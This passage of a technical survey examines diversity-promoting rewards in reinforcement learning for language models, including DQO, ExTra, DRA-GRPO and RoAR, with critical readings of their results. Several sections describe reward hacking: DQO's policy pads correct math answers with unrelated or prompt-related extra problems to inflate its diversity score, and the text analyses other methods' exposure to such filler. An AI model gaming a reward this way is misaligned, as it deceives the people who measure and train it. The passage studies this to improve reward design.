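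| Reward | Recommended cities | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Quality and mean distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 2.6 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 3.4 |

The effective number is one divided by the probability that two random draws name the same city. It gives little weight to cities that appear once, so the determinant's advantage is smaller by this measure than in the raw count of eleven cities against four. Three cities still account for 86 of the determinant model's 100 answers.

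With mean distance as the reward, two cities account for 85 answers. The researchers attribute this to the weakness in the four-vector example, but that is only part of the explanation, because a policy draws its answers independently. If it names two cities equally often, two answers match half the time, and the expected distance is half the distance between the cities. Adding a third city, equally far from both, and naming all three equally often would raise the expected distance to two thirds of the distance between any two cities.

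Mean distance alone therefore favours two cities only if they are unusually far apart in embedding space. Alternatively, the policy may have stopped sampling other cities before training could reinforce them. The names New Orleans and Asheville are probably not unusually far apart, since both cities are in the American South, but the responses also contained reasons for visiting, which may have increased the distance. The paper doesn't report the distances, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

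### Instructions and mathematics

The larger comparison used Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The policy had about 1 billion parameters for Dolly and 1.5 billion for GSM8K. Two other diversity methods served as baselines. GRPO-likelihood gives good answers extra reward when the model assigns them low probability, and GRPO-entropy rewards less predictable word choice.

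In the table, distinct-4 is distinct-n for four-word sequences, computed over ten responses. Self-ROUGE measures word overlap, as self-BLEU does, and the table shows one minus each score so that higher always means more varied. For Dolly, pass@1 is the reward model's score for one response and pass@10 is the best score among ten. For GSM8K, pass@1 and pass@10 are the percentages of problems solved with one and ten attempts.

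| Task and method | Distinct-4 | 1 − self-BLEU | 1 − self-ROUGE | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly: PPO | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly: GRPO-likelihood | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 5.86 | 8.50 |
| Dolly: GRPO-entropy | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| Dolly: DQO | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K: GRPO | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K: GRPO-entropy | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
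| GSM8K: DQO | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

On both tasks, DQO produced more varied responses than training for quality alone, with little or no loss in the quality of a single response. On Dolly, it did about as well as GRPO-likelihood. On GSM8K, GRPO-likelihood reached a distinct-4 of 0.86, but its pass@10 fell to 80.4. DQO avoided that drop, though GRPO-entropy solved slightly more problems than DQO in ten attempts, with less varied wording.

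The Dolly quality scores need some caution because the same reward model scored responses in training and evaluation. The paper also reports two different pass@1 scores for the same default setting, 5.92 and 6.56, a difference larger than DQO's 0.27 advantage over PPO.

All three variety measures in the table are lexical, as is distinct-1, which the paper also reports. None of them uses the training embedder, so the gains are not just the reward measured again. But Tevet and Berant found that lexical measures are worse than embeddings at distinguishing differences in content from differences in wording. DQO therefore makes the wording more varied, but its effect on the variety of ideas remains unclear from these results.

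### What readers and a judge noticed

GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated DQO's output as more varied than GRPO's on GSM8K (0.5 versus 0.2 out of 1) and more varied than PPO's on Dolly, news summaries and stories of three or four sentences (0.8 versus 0.4 on each). Its explanations were mostly about form. For GSM8K, it cited different opening phrases and step labels, and for Dolly, it cited lists and other formatting, along with some changes in tone and creative additions.

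According to the judge, DQO's stories introduced new character names and professions but kept a fairly consistent structure, with retired people reflecting on their past. This fits the expectation that names will change before plots, although the new professions also varied the characters' backgrounds somewhat.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a human study with 18 prompts. For each prompt, participants saw four responses from DQO and four from the baseline, and rated which set was more varied on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no preference. DQO averaged 0.66 and scored above 0.5 on 17 prompts. The researchers describe the human and GPT-4o-mini scores as highly correlated, but the correlation across their 18 published pairs is about 0.41. Participants and GPT-4o-mini both rated DQO as more varied overall, but agreed much less about which prompts showed the largest difference.

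GSM8K offers few opportunities for new solution methods. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* looked for problems with at least three distinct approaches that a small model could carry out, and only 9 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems met its criteria. On more suitable problems, it found that DQO produced no clear increase in the number of solution strategies over GRPO.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* also found that greater volume did not help solve GSM8K problems. Compared with the ordinary sampling setting that solved the most problems, its most diversity-focused setting raised the average log-determinant of ten solutions from −20.0 to −9.6. The share of problems with at least one correct solution went from 0.925 to 0.915, and the share of individual solutions that were correct fell from 0.682 to 0.502. The study used the larger Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B because all-MiniLM-L6-v2,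 the default in DQO, did not distinguish well between solutions with different structures.

### Changing the embedder and other settings

DQO's results depended little on the embedder. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time, with variety measured as one minus self-ROUGE. The default uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, cosine similarity, $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$.

| Changed setting | Dolly variety | Dolly pass@10 | GSM8K variety | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@10 |
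|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 8.74 | 0.31 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.55 | 8.57 | 0.28 | 76.5 | 90.9 |
| gte-small (Dolly), bge-base (GSM8K) | 0.53 | 8.50 | 0.28 | 77.4 | 90.4 |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.56 | 8.61 | 0.31 | 77.1 | 90.9 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 0.64 | 8.69 | 0.40 | 76.7 | 92.7 |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.66 | 8.90 | 0.36 | 77.5 | 92.0 |
| $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.86 | 6.38 | 0.52 | 73.3 | 93.9 |

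This shows that the increase in varied wording doesn't depend on one particular embedder. The policies may not have learned to vary the same content, though, since all the measures are lexical and many embedders are sensitive to wording.

The Gaussian kernel replaces each cosine similarity with $e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2}$, which for unit vectors equals $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the cosine distance. At a distance of 0.07, this gives a similarity of 0.932, compared with 0.930 for the cosine. The two kernels are almost the same for answers that are close together, so they should give similar results. They differ more for distant answers. For two answers at a right angle, the similarity is 0.37 with the Gaussian kernel and 0 with the cosine.

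The weight on the identity matrix mattered much more than the embedder or kernel. Halving it increased both variety and quality on the two tasks, which suggests the default suppresses the diversity reward too much. Reducing it to a tenth nearly halved pass@1 on Dolly, from 6.56 to 3.44, as the policy produced answers that were farther apart but worse. On GSM8K the same change lowered pass@1 by three points but raised pass@10 to 93.9. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs for any of these comparisons, so the smaller differences may be noise.

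### A retest on short stories

DQO increased variety much less in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, which used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Average quality rose from 0.922 to 0.983, largely because more stories reached a proper ending. The mean pairwise distance (half the cosine distance) rose only from 0.125 to 0.135. Human-written stories for the same prompts had a mean of 0.297, so DQO closed about 6% of the gap.

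Labels for the stories' content and style show a similarly small effect. Ten stories for one prompt covered 21.0% of the possible genres before training and 22.6% after it. Coverage of tones fell from 60.3% to 57.2%, coverage of narrative styles stayed at 54.2%, and names overlapped slightly more. Human readers gave DQO's stories 2.82 out of 5 for diversity, the lowest of the three trained models they compared, and 4.01 for quality. They didn't rate the original model, so their scores don't show whether DQO improved on it.

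### Padding after a correct answer

The GSM8K results above depend on a choice the researchers made after an earlier attempt with only an outcome reward failed. In that attempt, the policy learned to solve the problem, state the answer and then keep writing about something else. In the published example, it correctly works out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then begins a multiple-choice problem about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

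The extra text moves the embedding but doesn't change the outcome reward, because the answer is still correct. If each response in a group continues with a different problem, their embeddings move apart without any change in the solutions. A correctness gate would not stop this, because every padded response passes it. The padding was probably also easy to discover, because one problem often follows another in the collections of exercises used to train language models.

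Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues tried to fix the reward by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response. Irrelevant text should lower that similarity and therefore the diversity reward. After this change, the policy added text that looked related to the prompt. For example, one response correctly calculates how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, then continues with a new problem about how long Bobby walks his dog.

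A simplified calculation shows why this works. Three of four responses give only the correct answer and have the same embedding as the prompt. The fourth adds padding twice as long as its answer, and its embedding is the length-weighted average of the embeddings of the two parts. The padding has a cosine similarity of 0 with the prompt if it is unrelated and 0.5 if it is related.

| Padding | Original term, padded | Original term, each unpadded | Repaired term, padded | Repaired term, each unpadded |
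|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.615 | 0.279 | 0.275 | 0.279 |
| Related | 0.452 | 0.258 | 0.342 | 0.258 |

With the original diversity term, responses padded with unrelated text earn the most. The repair makes them earn slightly less than unpadded responses, but responses padded with related text still earn more because they stay similar enough to the prompt to avoid most of the penalty while differing from the other responses. The embedder can detect that two texts are both word problems about Bobby, but the repair needed a test of whether the second text helps answer the question.

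The researchers report that replacing the outcome reward with a reward model stopped the padding, but they give no rates of padding before or after the change. The reward model scores the whole response, so irrelevant text can lower the quality score even when the answer is correct. It can also give different scores to two correct solutions of different quality. This prevents padding only if the reward model lowers its score for the added text by more than the diversity term adds.

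This solution limits where DQO can be used, because many reasoning tasks rely on outcome rewards. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues consider outcome rewards inherently vulnerable when training combines them with another objective, and they leave the problem open. They don't report trying the simpler change of embedding only the text up to the final answer. This would remove the reward for starting a new problem afterwards, but a policy could still add irrelevant text before the answer.

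## Novelty among correct answers in reasoning training

Most reasoning training uses an outcome reward, the kind that led DQO's policy to pad its answers, because a program can check a final answer far more easily than anyone can judge a solution. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that, because this reward is the same for every correct solution, the objective depends only on the total probability of a correct response, not on how the policy divides that probability among solutions. In practice the division becomes very uneven, because training most often reinforces whichever solution the policy already samples most.

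d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this without an embedder, on tasks where a program can identify which of several valid solutions a response contains. With a 3-billion-parameter model, outcome-reward training reduced the variety of correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. On programming tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. Embeddings show the same trend. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), an embedding-based diversity score for correct solutions fell after GRPO on all six mathematics benchmarks, for example from 0.032 to 0.016 on GSM8K.

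Variety is useful partly because many uses of a reasoning model allow several attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, regardless of how varied its correct solutions are. Variety helps when different problems need different methods. Suppose method A solves only the first of two problems and method B solves only the second. A policy that always uses A solves half of them, however many attempts it gets. A policy that picks a method at random also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@16 is nearly 100%. Studies cited in *MS-TTRL* (2026) found that outcome-reward training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large $k$, as this example would lead us to expect.

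Pass@k also rises when the policy becomes more accurate, so a higher pass@k is not evidence of more variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled eight answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average.

The other reason is exploration. A policy that tries several approaches is more likely to find a correct answer to a hard problem, and GRPO learns nothing from a group without one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, divided GRPO's samples into more and less varied subsets and trained a model on each. With the more varied subset, the share of problems with no correct answer was 3.1 points lower, and test scores were 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. They measured variety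 by the overlap of words and formulas, so the result supports varied training data in general, not embedding distance specifically.

### A memory for each problem

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, reward novelty only among correct responses. For each problem, they keep the embeddings of the six most recent correct responses. A new correct response receives its distance from the closest item in a set $M_i$, which contains this memory and the response's correct siblings:

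$$b_i = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \max_{z \in M_i} \cos(z_i, z)\right)$$

A wrong response gets no bonus. The small memory and the nearest-neighbour distance avoid the problem with averages over a growing memory. But the memory holds six responses, the same number as each group, so one all-correct group replaces the whole memory, and a method that doesn't appear in that group counts as new again.

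When the policy solves a problem for the first time and only one response in the group is correct, there are no other correct responses to compare it with. The similarity is then set to zero, so the response gets a bonus of 1 whatever it contains. Distances between correct solutions are usually far smaller than 1, which makes part of the novelty reward a one-time bonus for solving a problem.

The gate matters because an ungated bonus can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that their own diversity bonus cannot change which policy is best. They define the bonus as a sum of changes in diversity from one token to the next, but apart from a discount, that sum equals the diversity of the finished response. The standard theorem requires this final diversity term to be zero. With a bonus weight of 2, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.9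 would earn 1.8, and a correct one with a diversity of 0.1 would earn 1.2. Their method avoids this because it also has a correctness gate.

*ExTra* uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as its embedder. In the forum post *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, luciancap001 quotes the model card as saying that the embedder truncates text after 256 word pieces by default. Responses in training could reach 4,096 tokens, so unless the researchers raised the embedder's limit, the novelty reward for a long solution depends only on its opening.

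*ExTra*'s second mechanism is for problems to which the policy produced no correct response. It takes a partial solution that the policy wrote with relatively little uncertainty about each next token, and has the policy continue from it later. Lower uncertainty only weakly predicted later success (uncertainty and success rate had a rank correlation of −0.23).

### Before or after normalization

*ExTra* adds the bonus to the advantage after GRPO has normalized the correctness rewards:

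$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{sd}(r)} + \gamma\, b_i$$

The table compares this with adding the bonus to the reward first, for two groups of six responses and $\gamma = 1$.

| Group | Response | Bonus | Advantage, bonus added before | Advantage, bonus added after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six correct | Five similar answers, each | 0.02 | −0.45 | 0.02 |
| All six correct | One different answer | 0.08 | 2.24 | 0.08 |
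| Three correct | Two similar correct answers, each | 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Three correct | One different correct answer | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Three correct | Three wrong answers, each | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the mixed group, it hardly matters whether the bonus is added before or after the rewards are normalized. In the all-correct group, adding it before normalization gives the different answer an advantage of 2.24, the same as a lone correct answer receives in a group of six, and gives the other five correct answers a negative advantage. Adding it after normalization keeps the effect proportional to the distance.

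Adding the bonus after GRPO subtracts the average also keeps distances out of that average, which avoids the error that Gao, Shi and colleagues identified. Hu, Jia and colleagues justify this order with algebra but don't report a training run with the bonus added before the subtraction.

Other projects add a bonus before normalization and limit its size. *DSDR* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives correct responses a capped bonus, half for distance from the other responses in the group and half for the share of formulas that none of those responses contain. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) computes novelty without embeddings, standardizes the score among the correct responses and limits the bonus to 20% of the maximum reward. These limits work in groups with both correct and incorrect responses, but in an all-correct group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant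 factor. A bonus weighted at 0.01 therefore produces the same advantages as one weighted at 1.

### What *ExTra* gained

Hu, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 250 steps and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average percentages.

| Version | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| Continuing partial solutions only | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1 | 70.6 |
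| Both (γ = 1) | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| Both, γ = 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| Both, γ = 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |
| Both, novelty from four-word sequences | 51.0 | 68.2 |
| Both, novelty from the policy's own surprise | 49.4 | 67.9 |

The novelty bonus produced most of the improvement. The full method improved less over GRPO with a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, raising pass@1 by 1.0 point and pass@16 by 2.6 points.

The averages give a lot of weight to very small tests. Nearly three quarters of the 6.8-point gain in pass@16 on Qwen3-1.7B comes from AIME24 and AIME25, two competition sets with 30 problems each. The gains there were 20 and 10 points, or nine more problems solved in total. The researchers report no repeated training runs, and the results for different values of the coefficient $\gamma$ look noisy. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.5 added 0.2 points to pass@1, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 added 3.8.

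Embedding novelty beat four-word novelty by 5 points on pass@16. Hu, Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that embeddings distinguish solution paths and not just wordings. The result is compatible with that, but they didn't check the solutions. Their strongest evidence of greater variety is a rise in log-determinant from 4.29 to 4.98, computed with the same family of embedder as the reward. Self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, fell only from 82.8 to 80.6. The embedding reward also added about 200 seconds to each training step, compared with 37 for four-word sequences.

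### Dividing the reward by similarity

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, compare whole responses within a group and keep no memory. They divide each response's reward by the sum of its cosine similarities to the whole group, itself included:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} \cos(z_i, z_j)}$$

The sum of a response's similarities to the others in its group is called a graph-cut score, because these are the links one would cut to separate the response from the group. Dividing the reward by this score acts as a soft gate, because a response with no reward gains nothing from being different. But the total reward includes a point for correct formatting, so a wrong answer with correct formatting can still gain from novelty.

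Chen, Zhu and colleagues present the division as a correction for how often the policy samples each kind of solution. It would be one if embeddings gave answers a similarity of 1 when they used the same method and 0 when they didn't. With five answers using one method and one using another, the sums would be 5 and 1, and each method would earn the same total. Real embeddings of answers to one problem are much closer together. With a similarity of 0.98 among the five and 0.92 to the sixth, the sums are 5.84 and 5.60, so the rare method gets only 4% more per answer instead of five times as much. *ExTra*'s proof that novelty counts newly discovered methods also assumes a similarity of zero between different methods.

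When every answer in a group is correct and the rewards are otherwise equal, normalization magnifies that 4% to the same advantages as in the table above, 2.24 for the rare answer and −0.45 for the others. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the 4% stays small. Their correctness reward was higher for shorter correct answers, so the rewards in a group were rarely exactly equal.

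DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, was trained on 7,000 problems. Adding the novelty reward raised average pass@1 over five benchmarks from 54.8 to 56.7 with GRPO and from 56.0 to 58.2 with Dr. GRPO. The first gain corresponds to four more correct answers out of about 1,500: two on AIME24, one on AMC23 and one on MATH-500. With another embedder, the gains were 1.5 and 1.6 points, and with the larger Qwen3-4B they were 0.9 and 0.8. Scores rose in all of these comparisons, but the paper reports neither pass@k for several attempts nor any measure of variety after training.

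The examples meant to show varied reasoning also provide mixed evidence. In one pair, the first solution tests numbers near half of 2015, while the second also uses the divisors of 2016, a real difference in method. In the pair featured in the main text, both solutions split a sequence into the same blocks, derive the same formula and add the same two subtotals. They differ mainly in how much deliberation they include.

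### Novelty only before success

Mishra and colleagues reward distance between the strategies in a single response only when none of them is correct, the opposite situation from *ExTra*. This reward is capped at 0.7 or less, below the flat bonus of 1 for a correct strategy, so novelty can raise a failed response above other failed responses but not above a successful one.

The best test of the similarity threshold is a comparison with a version that simply counts strategies. Both versions use the same flat bonus.

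| Test | Counting strategies | Counting distinct strategies, times distance |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| AIME problems, 1983–2025 | 9.9 | 13.3 |
| Medical exam questions | 48.8 | 49.6 |

The differences are small on GSM8K and the medical questions, and the 95% intervals overlap on GSM8K. The paper describes its 9.78 strategies per GSM8K problem as semantically distinct, but the measure counts every strategy with reasoning and a result, including repeats. Responses averaged 291 tokens, or about 30 per strategy, which leaves little room for different methods. On the AIME problems, accuracy rose even though the number of strategies fell from 2.70 to 2.60.

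### Rewarding agreement instead

Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, question whether unusual correct solutions deserve extra reward. They sampled 32 responses per problem from a GRPO-trained model. For each of 126 problems, they compared two correct solutions, the one most similar to the other correct solutions and the one least similar. An annotator who didn't know which was which found unresolved errors or insufficient support in 35% of the least similar solutions and 22% of the most similar. The largest difference was in contradictions within a solution. Length may explain part of this, since longer solutions offer more chances for error and may share a smaller proportion of their words with others.

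Their method, RoAR, therefore gives each correct response a bonus, added before normalization, for its mean similarity to the other responses in its group, including incorrect ones. Similarity is the equally weighted average of word overlap and the cosine similarity between all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings of the reasoning. If word overlap followed the same pattern in the all-correct group above, RoAR would exactly reverse the advantages, giving 0.45 to each of the similar answers and −2.24 to the different one.

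In the main results, average pass@1 was 49.5 with GRPO and 55.5 with RoAR. Son and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds, and these figures overstate RoAR's advantage because they compare GRPO's worst run with RoAR's best.

| Seed | GRPO, 1.5B | RoAR, 1.5B | GRPO, 4B | RoAR, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 75.4 | 74.4 |
| 7 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 73.2 | 75.9 |
| 2025 | 49.5 | 55.5 | 75.5 | 78.2 |

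The mean gains are 1.7 points with the smaller model and 1.4 with the larger, though GRPO scored higher on one seed at each size. The test of the correctness gate used only seed 2025. Rewarding agreement regardless of correctness lowered pass@1 from 55.5 to 51.9, which is still above GRPO's score for that seed but below its scores in the other two runs.

The evidence on reasoning quality is stronger. Son and colleagues took 100 problems that four trained models had all answered correctly and had people label the solutions without seeing the model names. The share with unresolved errors or insufficient support was 18% for RoAR, 32% for GRPO and 37% for the released *DRA-GRPO* model. GPT-6.1 Sol, applying the same guidelines, also rated RoAR best, but by a smaller margin, with 35% for RoAR, 42% for GRPO and 40% for *DRA-GRPO*. At 4 billion parameters, the human-labelled shares were 29% for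 RoAR and 36% for GRPO. RoAR therefore seems likely to have a lower error rate, but the results don't clearly show that *DRA-GRPO* reasons worse than plain GRPO.

### Do the findings conflict?

| Work | Texts compared | What earns the bonus | Reported pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Jia and colleagues | a response with correct siblings and recent correct responses | distance, if correct | 47.1 → 52.0 |
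| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | a whole response with all siblings | distance, in proportion to the reward | 54.8 → 56.7 |
| Mishra and colleagues | strategies within one response | distance, if no strategy is correct | 80.5 → 82.0 (GSM8K, against counting) |
| Son and colleagues | the reasoning with that of all siblings | similarity, if correct | 51.6 → 53.4 (mean of three seeds) |

*DRA-GRPO* and RoAR come closest to a direct conflict. They start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, use the same 7,000 problems and groups of six, and change the reward in opposite directions, yet both report higher accuracy. Random variation could account for much of these gains. In Son and colleagues' runs, GRPO alone varied by 3.7 points across three seeds, about twice the gain of either method. On the four benchmarks the two papers share, their GRPO baselines differ by 3.3 points (61.0 and 57.7), while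 *DRA-GRPO* improved on its own baseline by 0.7 points.

Both projects trained for 500 steps, but Son and colleagues used batch settings that imply about eight times as many responses per step, and a plain correctness reward without a preference for short answers. The accuracy results therefore don't show whether agreement or distance is the better reward.

When Son and colleagues allowed four attempts per problem, where rewarding distance should be an advantage, the *DRA-GRPO* model solved 63.7% of problems, GRPO 66.2% and RoAR 68.3%. RoAR's lead over *DRA-GRPO* is larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test problems, but its lead over GRPO is not. These results count against *DRA-GRPO* more than against novelty rewards in general. *ExTra* was tested with sixteen attempts, a different base model and a nearest-neighbour reward, and nobody has compared it directly with RoAR.

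RoAR doesn't seem to make the policy settle on one final answer. At least three of four answers matched on 48.8% of problems with RoAR and 48.7% with GRPO. But several methods can lead to the same answer, so these figures don't show whether agreement training reduces the number of methods the policy uses.

The findings about reasoning quality and coverage are compatible. An unusual correct solution may contain a new method or an uncorrected mistake, and the embeddings used by both kinds of reward don't distinguish the two. RoAR can suppress a valid minority method, as Son and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their pairs, the solution with higher agreement describes imports as exports, while the one with lower agreement gets the direction of trade right. A distance reward makes the opposite mistake when it gives extra credit to a solution that reaches the correct answer by luck through faulty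 steps. Adding a check on the reasoning to the correctness gate would address the distance reward's mistake, but it would take more computation, and outcome rewards are attractive because they need little.

### Filler after a correct answer

None of these papers reports checking whether the policy adds irrelevant text after a correct answer, a loophole that DQO's policy exploited and that any correctness gate would miss. How much this text raises the novelty reward depends on what each method embeds.

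In *ExTra*, filler after a long solution would probably earn no novelty bonus, because the embedder cuts off text after 256 word pieces. Filler at the beginning or after a shorter solution could earn one. Hu, Jia and colleagues don't report response lengths, and their reward has no length penalty.

*DRA-GRPO* is more vulnerable to padding, since its embedder reads up to 8,192 tokens and the responses in training were at most 3,584. Suppose six correct answers are identical except that one adds unrelated text half as long as the answer. If the embedding is a length-weighted average and the added text's embedding is at a right angle to the answer's, the padded response's similarity to the others falls to 0.89 and it earns 7.7% more reward than each of them. The preference for short answers discourages padding only if it reduces the total reward by more than this gain. The audit by Son and colleagues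 is the closest thing to an independent check on the trained model, but they labelled errors, and true but irrelevant text would not count as one.

The formula term gives *DSDR* another weakness. If a response contains four formulas that its siblings also use, its formula score is 0. Starting another exercise with four new formulas would raise the score to 0.5 without changing the solution. High formula diversity can also accompany repetitive text. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, a diversity method called R1-Zero-Div scored 0.99 for formula diversity on MATH-500, compared with 0.42 for the base model, but it scored 0.33 for varied word sequences, compared with the base model's 0.48.

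The reward used by Mishra and colleagues closes this loophole because it gives no reward for novelty once any strategy is correct. Extra strategies can still earn format points up to a limit, and the researchers acknowledge that a policy could game the reward with superficially different strategies. Average response length was higher than with training on correctness, format and length, increasing from 266 to 291 tokens on GSM8K and from 283 to 490 on the medical questions. Accuracy on the medical questions also rose by 3.2 points, but the researchers don't report how much of the added text contributed to that gain.

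## An audit of what varied in mathematics solutions

A policy can become more accurate, or spread its embeddings farther apart, without learning new ways to solve a problem. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* checks for new methods directly by sorting correct solutions by method. The researchers tested whether embedding distance and other diversity measures could detect these differences in method. They also counted how many methods remained after training with DQO, the reward based on the volume spanned by the embeddings of a group of solutions.

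### What counts as a different approach

Approach-level diversity, as the researchers define it, is variation in the strategies behind correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the structural definitions, meaning how the solver sets the problem up, for example with an auxiliary function or by direct substitution
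- the representational viewpoint, such as geometry with or without coordinates

Differences in wording, notation, layout and level of detail don't count.

One problem in the paper is to find the length of the angle bisector from C in a triangle with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. All six solutions shown start by finding that the bisector cuts AB into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then use a standard formula for the length of a bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. It is debatable whether the standard formula and Stewart's theorem count as different methods, because the formula follows from the theorem.

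To see whether people could apply the definition, the researchers chose 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They labeled half the pairs as sharing an approach. Two of 17 annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, then judged each pair without seeing those labels. The two agreed on 64 pairs, or 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. Agreement was 91% on intermediate algebra but only 67% on geometry and on counting and probability, so the definition is much less dependable in those two subjects. The researchers settled the disputed pairs themselves.

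For larger tests, they used GPT-5.2 as a judge to sort all the correct solutions to a problem by approach. With early prompts, it separated solutions that differed only in notation or formatting, so the final prompt tells it to merge solutions whenever a distinction is unclear. It matched the human reference on 85% of the pairs and differed on two of the 64 on which the annotators agreed. These figures imply that it matched the researchers' decision on six of the 16 disputed pairs. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a check, also reached 85%, but matched about 57 of the 64 clear pairs and 11 of the 16 disputed ones. GPT-5.2 is therefore a good substitute for human annotators on clear pairs but unreliable on disputed ones.

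Many problems have only one sensible method. To exclude these, the researchers had GPT-5.2 propose four approaches to each problem and a 4-billion-parameter model try each approach eight times. They kept problems for which at least three distinct approaches led to a correct answer. About a third of the 7,500 MATH training problems passed, and 469 of these became the evaluation set. Almost no GSM8K problems passed, compared with 49% of the harder competition problems in OlympiadBench.

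### Shared setup and rewording

Most correct solutions to a problem restate the same conditions, take some of the same first steps and present the answer in the same format. The researchers call this shared text "scaffolding". They measured it by finding, for each word in a solution, the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain it, then averaging these shares. The median over problems was 61.2%. This overstates the shared mathematics, since words like "the" count too, but the score still separates problems with more shared text from problems with less. In the half of problems with more shared text, both cosine distance and bigram distance (based on overlap in pairs of adjacent words) were much worse at distinguishing approaches.

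A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a solution's embedding is the length-weighted average of a shared part, with weight $s$, and a part specific to its approach, and that all the different parts are at right angles. Two solutions with entirely unrelated approaches then have a distance of

$$1 - \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

This is 0.31 when solutions share 60% of their text and 0.06 when they share 80%. So a change of approach in a solution with a long setup may earn a smaller reward than a change of wording in a solution with a short setup.

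Rewording causes the opposite error. The researchers wrote three paraphrases of each solution at each of two levels. The milder level changed only local wording or notation, for instance writing $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$. The stronger level also changed the presentation, for instance by condensing a full explanation. Local rewording alone pushed pairs with the same approach farther apart than pairs with different approaches, and changing the presentation added little.

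That comparison is uneven because the researchers reworded the same-approach pairs but left the different-approach pairs unchanged. It shows that rewording can increase distance more than a change of method does, but not how often this happens in ordinary samples. Errors also occur without deliberate paraphrasing. In one set of three real solutions, A and B both use the discriminant of a quadratic but arrange the algebra differently, while B and C use different methods in similar notation. Cosine and bigram distance are both larger between A and B than between B and C.

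### Detecting one more approach

The researchers next tested whether a measure can rank whole sets of solutions. They drew two sets of four correct solutions to the same problem, one covering one more approach than the other, and checked how often the measure scored the set with more approaches higher. They call this rate concordance, and guessing gives 50%. The last column of the table shows how many of the six pairs of solutions in each set use different approaches.

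| Comparison | Less varied set | More varied set | Pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | 4 | 2 + 2 | 0 or 4 |
| Two approaches or three | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Three approaches or four | 2 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 or 6 |

The audit tested five measures on solutions from three models: bigram distance, self-BLEU, cosine distance, the share of unique equations, and a method that has a language model summarize each solution into steps and then compares the steps' embeddings. All five did reasonably well at distinguishing sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two, but concordance dropped substantially for two approaches against three and for three against four. The drop also appeared with sets of six solutions, with problems from OlympiadBench, and with other embedders, including two built for computer code.

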